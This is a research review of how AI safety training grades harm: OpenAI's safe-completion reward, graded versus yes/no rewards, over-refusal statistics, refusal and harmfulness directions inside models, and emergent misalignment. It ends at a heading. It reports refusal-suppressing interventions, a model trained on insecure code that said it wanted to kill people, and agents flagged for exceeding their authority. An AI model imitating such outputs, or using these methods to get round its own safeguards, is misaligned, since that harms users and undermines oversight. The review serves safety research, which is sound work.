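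Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, a model reads the policy for the prompt's category, reasons about it and writes an answer. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the new model on the reasoning and answer, so it learns to apply the rules from memory. The new model learns three kinds of response from these examples: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance without operational detail where the policy restricts the topic, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

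In the second stage, reinforcement learning, one judge scores how well the response complies with the category's policy (s, from 0 to 1) and another scores how helpful it is (h, also from 0 to 1). The reward is

r = h × s.

A response can earn a high helpfulness score either by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. OpenAI's earlier rule-based rewards, by contrast, mostly checked the form of a response.

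OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model refused any request that came close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the model considers whether its answer would make harm materially easier, so it may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. It should still refuse a user who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information is harmless.

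### What the graded score rewards

The table gives invented scores for five responses to a question about car theft. The last column shows the reward if the judge scored every violation as 0, however mild.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Graded reward | Yes/no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 |
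| Overview within the policy | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of 0. But a mildly violating answer can receive a higher reward than a fully compliant one if its extra detail is useful enough, as it does here by a small margin. A graded reward should therefore make severe failures rarer, but could make mild ones more common.

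The score distinguishes degrees of harm only near the safe end of the scale. OpenAI gives 0 to every "severe or definitive" violation and reserves intermediate values for borderline, low-severity ones. Instructions for a nerve agent and instructions for insurance fraud would both score 0. In the running example, response A, which gives working weapon instructions, and response C, which reveals where someone lives, would probably both score 0 too. A score of 0.8 has the same effect on the reward whether it comes from the policy on erotic content or the policy on weapons. Categories are weighted differently only to the extent that the policies are stricter about some harms than others.

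### Two comparisons

OpenAI trained and compared two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a released model that had safe-completion training, but those two differ in architecture, training data and general ability besides their safety training.

Each of the four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT conversations four times. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit activity, and the rest concerned hate, erotic content or sensitive information. An AI grader labelled each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also classed each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (the user's purpose was unclear).

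In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Safe answers also became more helpful in both pairs. In the controlled pair, their helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point, partly because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives scores up to 3.

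Three to five people then compared each pair of answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. They rated safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) without seeing OpenAI's policies.

| | Refusal training, controlled | Safe completions, controlled | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rating of 2 or 3 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Average safety rating | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
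| Judged more helpful than its pair | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The differences in average safety are statistically significant but small. The difference in helpfulness is much larger, so reviewers mostly noticed better help at about the same level of safety.

### Did the failures become milder?

Yuan and colleagues had an AI grader sort the unsafe answers into four levels of harm: negligible, low, moderate and high. In both pairs, the model with safe-completion training had a smaller share of its unsafe answers rated moderate or high. The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risks, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the two versions were about equally safe on these prompts, and the one with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful.

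The proportion of unsafe answers that are serious can fall without any reduction in serious harm. If one model gives 40 serious and 60 mild unsafe answers, and another gives 40 serious and 160 mild, the serious share is 40% for the first and 20% for the second. Yuan and colleagues also measured each harm level as a share of all answers, safe and unsafe, and still found a shift towards milder harm, so extra mild failures can't explain the whole result.

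The human ratings support the same conclusion, as the worst failures declined faster than failures in general in both pairs of models. In the controlled pair, the share of answers rated 0 or 1 fell by about a quarter, from 13% to 10%, while the share rated 0, or clearly unsafe, fell by a third. Between o3 and GPT-5, the share rated 0 or 1 fell by a third and the share rated 0 fell by half.

In one result from the controlled pair, however, safe-completion training slightly increased unsafe answers to malicious requests for illicit help. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably of low severity. That would fit the reward, which can favour a useful answer that goes slightly too far. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that a model trying to help within limits will sometimes misjudge them and give away information that a bare refusal would not.

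The harm levels are ambiguous because they combine severity with likelihood. An extremely unlikely catastrophe fits both negligible harm, which covers anything with an extremely low likelihood, and high harm, which covers anything with a severe worst case. Biological risks often fit both definitions, so the figures of 14.7% and 42.7% depend on which level the grader chose.

### Which change made the difference?

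The controlled comparison tests safe-completion training as a whole. That training included examples of partial help, rewards for good alternatives, and a judge that assessed the output rather than whether the model had refused correctly. Any of these could make failures milder without a graded penalty. A model that has learned to leave out operational detail will probably omit some of it even when it misjudges a request, whereas a model that has learned only to comply or refuse gives a full answer when it wrongly complies.

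To isolate the effect of grading, OpenAI would need a third version with the same examples, policies and helpfulness score, but with s rounded to 0 or 1. It would also have to choose a cut-off for rounding. A cut-off at 0.5 would treat the slightly too detailed overview in the table as fully safe and give it a reward of 0.9, while a cut-off just below 1 would give it a reward of 0. Since a yes/no reward can be more lenient or stricter than a graded one, a fair test should include both kinds.

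There is a theoretical reason to expect grades to help. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* calculates how often a group of responses to one prompt contains both safe and unsafe ones. If each of G responses is safe with probability p, that chance is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

When only 5% of responses are safe, about a third of groups of eight contain both safe and unsafe responses. Nearly all the other groups are entirely unsafe, so the model learns nothing from them under a yes/no reward. Severity grades could show which of the eight responses was least harmful.

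*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* points out that, with graded scores, GRPO may reinforce a response that is still unsafe. Suppose seven responses in a group score 0 and the eighth scores 0.3. Because GRPO rescales scores within the group, the eighth response gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it had been perfectly safe and scored 1.

### Closer tests of graded rewards

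The comparison of probability and yes/no rewards by Lee and colleagues comes closest to varying only the grading, because only the reward on harmful prompts differed. Besides the effects on the judge's blind spot described earlier, they report these results for two Llama training runs of each kind:

| Measure | Original model | Probability reward | Yes/no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 28.7% | 4.0%, 15.3% | 16.3%, 16.7% |
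| Harm score, StrongREJECT | 0.018 | 0.009, 0.013 | 0.021, 0.022 |
| Refusals of safe prompts, XSTest | 8.0% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 4.8%, 2.8% |
| Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | 28.7% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% |

StrongREJECT is another set of harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful. The probability reward did better than the yes/no reward on both HarmBench and StrongREJECT, although one of its runs was only slightly better on HarmBench. It didn't reduce over-refusal compared with the yes/no reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, which had no yes/no run, the probability reward raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9%.

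Because the judge's probability measures confidence, an obvious insult can get a higher probability of harm than obscure but dangerous instructions. Lee and colleagues also didn't report whether the remaining failures were mild or severe.

Jiang and colleagues ranked violations by severity, but tested the effect only on the reward model. For each harm category, a language model listed types of violation, such as images of severed body parts in the violence category, and ordered them from worst to mildest. It then wrote a series of policies, the loosest banning only the worst few types and each stricter one banning more. The researchers trained the reward model to give a response a lower safety score under a stricter policy, using only pairs of policies whose order passed a statistical test. They checked 100 of these pairs by hand and agreed with the order in 85%.

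This training taught the reward model something about severity. On human comparisons from the Safe RLHF dataset, it picked the safer response 76.6% of the time with the severity data and 66.1% without. On test pairs built by the same method as the training data, the figures were 76.2% and 58.3%. Neither version was trained on the other kind of data that Jiang and colleagues added, so these differences isolate the effect of the severity data.

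Jiang and colleagues then used the full reward model to train a chat model, Mistral-7B, under five safety policies. Like OpenAI, they multiplied safety by helpfulness. With online reinforcement learning, the resulting models were safer and more helpful than models trained with the guard model LlamaGuard as the safety judge. They were also more helpful than models trained with an ordinary Llama chat model as the judge, but less safe under every policy. Under an Arab publisher's policy, for example, helpfulness was 4.75 versus 3.80, and safety was 0.77 versus 0.92. Jiang and colleagues see the less helpful models as too cautious. They didn't train a chat model with the version of the reward model that lacked severity data, so the effect of severity on the chat model's behaviour is unknown.

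### Over-refusal depends on how safe answers score

Grading unsafe answers by severity does not distinguish between safe answers. A bare refusal and a careful, useful answer can both have a perfect safety score, and the refusal is easier to learn. Over-refusal therefore depends mainly on what else the reward measures.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model with a graded safety reward in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. OpenAI's moderation service scored each answer from 0 to 1 in several harm categories, and the reward was 1 minus the worst score, or 1 if every score was below 0.1. When they trained the model only on harmful prompts, it soon earned nearly the maximum reward, but its reasoning became shorter and it began to refuse harmless requests. They therefore added harmless and ambiguous prompts with a separate reward for completing the task.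 This setup balanced safety and refusal better than using one general preference score for every prompt.

Other researchers have designed rewards that discourage refusal. In *AlphaAlign* (2025), refusing a harmless request earns zero, while a relatively helpful answer earns a positive reward. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) awards up to 0.5 for safety on sensitive prompts and another 1.0 for answering instead of refusing. If the two scores are simply added, a safe answer earns 1.5 and a refusal 0.5, but an unsafe answer could earn 1.0, twice as much as the refusal. Multiplying the scores, as OpenAI does, avoids this problem because an answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing.

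A reward can also be higher for some safe answers than for others, as the three-level reward in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* is. The pass/fail judge that Reflection AI used for Beam gives a bare refusal at least as much credit as a helpful redirection.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* reports that, in an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a special reward for harmless prompts reduced refusals of safe prompts most when combined with a penalty for drifting from the original model on those harmless prompts. The model refused 14.4% of safe XSTest prompts when trained with neither, 7.8% with only the penalty, 6.6% with only the reward, and 1.2% with both.

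In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) attribute over-refusal partly to giving a model's reasoning and its final answer the same reward. They reward the reasoning for exploring harmful interpretations of a harmful prompt, up to a limit, and the answer for being safe. When they applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole text, the reasoning became increasingly harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part gave a better balance between safety and refusal than the method of Kim, Tajwar and colleagues on a model of the same size. The gain came from assigning rewards to the right part of the text, which grading harm by severity wouldn't do on its own.

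### Severity in later safety reports

OpenAI's later safety reports give little evidence on whether failures have continued to become milder. In the GPT-5 system card, the safety report for that model, OpenAI repeated the finding that failures had become less severe. But in an October 2025 addendum, OpenAI used a yes/no measure, "not_unsafe", as its main metric for sensitive conversations. In the May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI compared models by category and found statistically significant differences from the previous model only for gore and disallowed sexual content.

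Despite its name, the "safe completion rate" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is also a yes/no measure. It is the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. Two models could have the same rate in a category even if one failed by giving slightly too much detail and the other by giving complete instructions. Cancer researchers also lose information about severity when they record only whether a patient had a dose-limiting toxicity.

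The system card does use severity elsewhere. It covers high-severity scenarios in which signs of self-harm or violence emerge over a conversation, but severity there describes the situation rather than the model's response. It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is closer to counting adverse events by grade, but it concerns what an agent does on its own initiative, such as exceeding its authority, rather than how much harmful help it gives users.

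## Do trained models treat harm as one thing or many?

Training against a single harm score could give a model one general idea of harm, which it applies to fraud, self-harm and weapons alike. Safety training on one kind of harm would then make the model safer on the others, and using a single score would lose little. But the model could instead learn separate habits for separate kinds of harm. It might become much safer on fraud while staying weak on privacy, and its average score could still look good. Researchers have looked for evidence in how often models refuse each kind of request and in how models represent harm internally.

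### Refusal rates by category

Models refuse some kinds of harmful request far more reliably than others. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark of risks named in laws and company policies, tested 22 models in 45 categories and found none that refused consistently in all of them. The models refused hate speech most reliably. Political persuasion and automated decision-making were among the categories they refused least. Refusal rates varied a lot even between narrower types of hate speech.

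Its successor, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), gives results for 14 models. Each of its narrowest categories has eight prompts, two in each of four languages. An AI judge scores a refusal as 1, a partial or evasive answer as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. The models differ greatly in these three broader categories:

| Category | Average score | Range | Models below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk financial activities | 0.69 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 1 |
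| Political persuasion | 0.39 | 0.02 to 1.00 | 7 |
| Advice in heavily regulated industries | 0.29 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 8 |

Two models scored 1.00 in all three categories. Another scored 0.79 on financial activities and 0.03 on regulated advice, so its safety training had not produced a single general readiness to refuse.

A low score isn't necessarily a failure. Some developers want their models to answer legal and medical questions, and *AIR-Bench 2024* warns that refusing everything may not be ideal. The scores show that models treat categories differently, but deciding which differences are failures requires a policy.

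Other tests have found similar patterns. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test for models that handle images, models refused most strongly on child sexual exploitation and suicide or self-harm, and were less defensive about privacy and intellectual property. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories, and found refusal rates above 80% in all but four: malware, political campaigning, privacy violation and tailored financial advice.

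However, a category doesn't determine how a model behaves. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same biology prompts. Three of them refused 0.6% of the prompts, while Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9%. Refusals also didn't always rise with risk. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the prompts written as legitimate research requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones.

### Averages across categories

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models declined 79% of harmful requests and complied, fully or in part, with the other 21%. They declined 95% of requests about violent crimes and 92% about sex-related crimes, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. Someone who saw only the overall rate would underestimate refusals in the first two categories and overestimate them in the third.

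An average also depends on how many prompts each category has. The categories in HarmBench, the set of harmful requests that several earlier experiments used, vary widely in size. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a public safety ranking, counts 100 items on copyright, 67 on cybercrime and only 25 on harassment among the 398 that it analysed. A model that failed only the harassment items would score 93.7%, while one that failed only the copyright items would score 74.9%. The second model would look much less safe, although most people would probably prefer a chatbot that reproduces song lyrics to one that helps users harass people.

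### Training on one category and testing on others

If models learn harm as one thing, training on one category should improve the others. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tested a way to make models refuse more by changing a small, selected part of the network, usually less than 5% of its parameters. One version of Llama-3.1-8B learned only from prompts about crime, but it also refused more on three general sets of harmful requests:

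| Share of prompts refused | Original model | After training on crime |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts about crime | 42.2% | 83.6% |
| HarmBench | 84.5% | 100.0% |
| SORRY-Bench | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 32.0% | 83.8% |
| Harmless prompts | 1.2% | 2.6% |

The training more than doubled refusals on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that try to get around safety training, and cut non-refusals to a fifth of their earlier number on SORRY-Bench, which covers many categories of unsafe request. All of these sets include crimes, so part of the improvement may come from ordinary learning about crime, but changes this large would be surprising if the model had learned about crime alone. Kasliwal and colleagues also found that the parts of the network most important for refusal overlapped substantially across harm categories.

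Some categories were hard to improve even with their own training data. After training on health, Gemma-3-12B refused only 14.2% of harmful health prompts, whereas one model trained on hate speech refused 92.8% of harmful prompts on that subject. The researchers had chosen settings that kept refusals of harmless prompts low, and harmful health questions often look much like harmless ones. A tendency to refuse that is shared across categories helps little if the model can't distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones.

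### Shared parameters behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked whether different kinds of harmful answer depend on the same parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They estimated how much each parameter contributed to harmful answers, excluded those that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the most important of the rest to zero. These made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers fell sharply, even under attacks that normally get around refusal, and most general abilities survived.

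They then selected parameters using one of five categories (adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation) and measured harmful answers in another. They removed prompts that belonged to both categories. When they went from malware to privacy violation, for example, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. In almost every pairing, parameters selected for one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the other. The parameters for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, while those for harmful answers and trivia questions had almost no parameters in common.

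After the change, the models were more cautious and refused more harmless questions about finance. But refusals alone don't seem to explain the drop in harmful answers, because harmful answers also fell sharply when the researchers prevented the models from refusing. The models then often wrote incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer.

The results still don't show that a model has a single "harm" component. Orgad and colleagues point out that the parameters are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only these parameters stops working altogether. Models without these parameters could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The shared parameters are therefore involved in producing harmful answers, and recognising harm could work quite differently.

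### Emergent misalignment

Harmful behaviour sometimes spreads from one narrow subject to unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models began giving harmful answers to ordinary questions that had nothing to do with code. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on harmful recommendations about extreme sports. Between 27% and 35% of each copy's answers to questions outside its subject were misaligned. The researchers ranked 368 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by their contribution to the misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

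They tested whether these heads mattered by giving the top five in each copy their original behaviour again:

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the harmful training | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| With the top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| With five random heads restored | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets. Restoring the selected heads removed about three-quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports copies, but less than half in the medical one. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three copies also started from the same model and learned to give reckless advice, so they had more in common than fraud and hate speech do.

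Orgad and colleagues used the same three subjects and also found shared parameters. When they removed the parameters for one subject before the harmful training, misalignment usually fell, even when the training was on another subject. Removing the parameters they had earlier found behind harmful answers didn't have this effect. A model can have one shared mechanism for answering harmful requests and another for emergent misalignment, which makes it harder to treat either one as the model's concept of harm.

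Training a model on one kind of harm may lead to other kinds because it erodes safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of one Qwen model: before instruction fine-tuning, after it, and after further training on insecure code. In one example, the model is asked for a wish and replies that it would like to kill people who threaten it. Instruction fine-tuning made this reply much less likely, and training on insecure code returned it to about its original likelihood. Giordani concludes that the harmful training eroded earlier alignment rather than creating new behaviour. He also found an internal signal that was active for both insecure code and other harmful answers.

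The apparent purpose of the training data matters too. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when the requests for the same insecure code gave an educational reason. Giordani reports that the two versions of the data pushed the model's parameters in different and often opposite directions. But he first subtracted the average of both groups, which makes any two distinct groups look opposed, so the opposition is weaker evidence than it seems. The difference in behaviour that Betley and colleagues found is firmer evidence that the spread of misalignment doesn't depend only on the text the model learns to write.

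### Separate directions for different harms

While a model reads a prompt, it represents each word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average the activations for many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction, an arrow from "harmless" to "harmful" in the space of activations. They compare two directions a and b by their cosine similarity,

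cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60°. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 0, so 0.5 is a strong resemblance but far from identity.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, calculated one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either one to a model's activations could make it refuse a harmless request. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". The harmfulness direction varied more between risk categories than the refusal direction did.

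Maruyama and Pace, in *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, followed seven of BeaverTails' categories through 39 stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers release intermediate versions. The directions for the seven categories were related at every stage but never merged. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the direction for general harm, discrimination was further away, and privacy was furthest. Most of this arrangement appeared early in pretraining, long before any safety training. Instruction fine-tuning later moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm.

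Privacy may differ from the other categories for a superficial reason, such as the wording of its prompts. Maruyama and Pace found that their directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even when the model had learned almost nothing, so the directions must have been detecting particular words and sentence forms. When they rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, early performance fell in some categories but stayed near perfect for violence and privacy.

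The same problem affects the ten-category readout that Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) describe in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They trained a simple formula to identify kinds of harm from Qwen2.5-7B's activations on harmful prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset. Given one random prompt from a category and one from outside it, the formula scored the first higher 93.7% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. Harassment had the lowest figure (88.9%) and hate the highest (97.2%). But the average was already 90.3% at the first of the model's 28 layers, where the model has processed little beyond the words themselves, and the later layers added only 3.4 points.

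### What remains without general harm

A more careful test compares prompts that differ in little except their harmfulness. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, wrote such pairs for the 11 CatQA categories. One prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors, for example, and its partner asks for a plan to grow heirloom tomatoes. From these pairs they calculated a direction v for each category and a direction g, with length 1, for harm in general. They then removed the general part from each category:

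residual = v − (v · g) × g.

If v is (3, 4) and the general-harm direction g is (1, 0), the cosine between them is 0.6, and subtracting the part of v that lies along g leaves a residual of (0, 4). The residual is at right angles to g, so if general harm were all that mattered, adding the residual to a harmless prompt should not make the prompt seem harmful.

The residuals for some categories made models judge harmless instructions harmful, most often those for hate and adult content. The residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for the other five categories had little or none. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. Apparently, the residuals for fraud or malware carry information about the subject matter, while those for hate also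 carry some information about harm.

Refusal was less consistent across models, with rank correlations between them of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, the hate residual raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless prompts. The residual for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points and made it refuse 7.1%. With about 100 prompts, 7.1% is only seven refusals, and Park and colleagues counted refusals by searching for fixed phrases, which could miss some. Still, a few missed refusals would not explain the hate residual's 60-point gap between judging prompts harmful and refusing them.

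### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. The rest include refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Refusals for safety reasons resembled each other more than they resembled the other kinds.

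Some of this similarity may come from the method. The researchers subtracted the same harmless average to get ten of the 11 directions. If this average and the averages for two kinds of refusal were all equally far apart, the two directions would be 60° apart, giving a cosine of 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing special in common. The cosines alone therefore don't show how much the kinds of refusal share.

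What happened when Joad and colleagues added the directions to models' activations is more informative. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each unaltered model refused half of each. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless ones, for four of the directions:

| Direction added | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
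| Hate speech | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Professional advice | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 98%, 97% | 92%, 90% | 97%, 100% |
| Incomplete request | 92%, 94% | 65%, 70% | 50%, 47% |

Adding the hate speech direction made the models refuse nearly everything, not just hate speech, and so did adding most of the other directions. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. Their table slightly exaggerates the similarity, because directions with different effects look alike once they all reach 100% refusal. The direction for incomplete requests had much less effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen. But refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at weaker settings.

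The directions did change how models refused. The directions for hate speech and crime produced moral judgements, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. When the researchers split the activations into simpler features, they found a small core shared by all kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to a few kinds. Refusal also had more than one component. When the researchers suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities.

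### Many kinds of recognition, one response?

Most of these findings are consistent with a model recognising many kinds of harm but responding to them through a largely shared tendency to refuse. This would explain why Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories than refusal directions did, and why training on crime made Llama refuse more on general tests.

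Park and colleagues found a possible link between the two stages. When they added a category's residual at one layer, the general harm signal usually grew in later layers, and by more than when they added random directions. The residual contained none of the general harm signal at the layer where they added it, so later layers must have converted part of the specific signal into the general one.

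Reblitz-Richardson (2026) provides further support from OLMo 3 in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. He swapped parts of the model's internal moral information between 42 matched pairs of requests. As he swapped more, the model's moral judgements changed more and more, but its refusals soon stopped changing, so they seemed to depend on a single signal of harm. Llama's refusals, however, depended on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear.

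A shared response doesn't by itself explain why refusal rates differ between categories. The lower refusal rate for privacy violations on CatQA doesn't seem to come from a failure to detect them, since privacy had one of the highest scores, 96.3%, in the readout by Howard and colleagues. However, the two results come from different tests, and the readout may rely on wording. The hate residual in Qwen is a clearer case, since the model classified prompts as harmful and answered them anyway. Kinds of harm must also differ in how strongly they are connected to the refusal response.

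A model may answer too many harmful requests in one category for different reasons. It may fail to notice that a question about medicines is dangerous, or it may notice and still answer because its training rarely penalised such answers. More examples of dangerous questions should help in the first case, and a stricter policy or a larger penalty should help in the second. Refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, but asking the model separately whether the request is harmful sometimes can.

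Training that strengthens the shared response to fix one weak category may also increase refusals elsewhere, including on harmless requests. This effect was small in the experiment by Kasliwal and colleagues. It was extreme when Joad and colleagues added refusal directions directly, because that bypassed whatever the model uses to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Does training with one score cause the sharing?

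These studies examined finished models, and researchers can't tell from a finished model alone which part of its training produced a given feature. None of the studies trained the same model twice, once with a single harm score and once with a separate score for each category.

A single score is unlikely to have caused the separate directions for different harms. In OLMo 3, these directions appeared early in pretraining, when the model was only learning to predict text. Text about fraud differs from text about violence, so representing them differently should help a model predict both, however its developers train it later.

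The shared response is a better candidate, because much of it comes from later training. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.155 between OLMo 3's refusal direction and the nearest equivalent before instruction fine-tuning. This is above chance, so the earlier model had a weak tendency to refuse, but most of the direction was new. The parameters behind harmful answers also became easier to separate from those for ordinary tasks during training. Orgad and colleagues found that this separation went beyond refusal in OLMo 3 only from the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage onward. They saw no such separation in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training. They consider alignment training the likely cause, but acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could rule out the effect of additional training in general.

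Even if safety training creates the shared response, the single score may not be the reason. Many models learn to refuse from examples that use similar wording for every kind of harm. Howard and colleagues report that when Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful prompts from one standard set, 87 of its 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". A model that has to produce the same opening for fraud, hate and weapons could develop a single internal mechanism for doing so under any scoring system.

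Some evidence suggests that labels can change this. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a model to mark each refusal with a special token for its category. They obtained separate directions for the categories and used them to control several kinds of refusal. The labels were part of the text the model learned to write, not scores for its responses. A developer might therefore get separate control over categories from the training examples, without separate reward or cost models.

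The results may also depend on the generation of model. Nearly all the internal studies used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, many released in 2024 or earlier. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Llama-3.1-8B gave no reason in 77% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of cases. A newer model that explains its refusals, or gives the partial answers that safe-completion training encourages, may not respond so uniformly to different kinds of harm.

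A direct test would start from one model and one set of responses, each graded separately for every harm category. Researchers would train one copy of the model on the total grade and another with a separate limit for each category, using the same refusal examples for both. They would then compare how much refusal rates vary between categories, and whether training on crime still improves how the model handles privacy. If the copies differed in their internal directions but not in these results, the choice of score would matter little for behaviour.

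## Can harm from AI models be observed and attributed as drug harm is?

Drug safety staff grade events that have already happened to a patient, while people who label a language model's response usually grade what might happen if somebody acted on it. A case in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a safety test for medical AI, shows the difference. A 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a grade 3 reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asks whether she can continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a slower infusion with preventive medicines, which Wu and colleagues present as the weaker answer. Any grade for the advice, unlike the grade for her reaction, is a prediction, because no patient received an infusion on Gemini's recommendation.

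### Grading harm that hasn't happened

Medicine has scales for both observed and potential harm. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) contrasts the World Health Organization's harm scale, which sorts observed outcomes from no harm to death, with the Dean and Barber scale for medication errors, which scores potential harm when the outcome is unknown. A pharmacist who catches a tenfold overdose before the patient takes it can still score the harm it would have caused. Researchers also use the WHO scale for predicted harm. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used it to grade harmful next steps that researchers had generated for 61 published cases.

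So AI developers can grade severity without an observed outcome, but the grade is then a prediction, not a description of what happened. Bad advice could lead to many different outcomes, some more likely than others. A single scale that mixes severity with likelihood, such as the harm levels in OpenAI's comparison of o3 and GPT-5, is therefore ambiguous. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by scoring likelihood and severity separately. But checking such predictions requires observed outcomes, which AI researchers rarely have.

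### Did the answer cause the harm?

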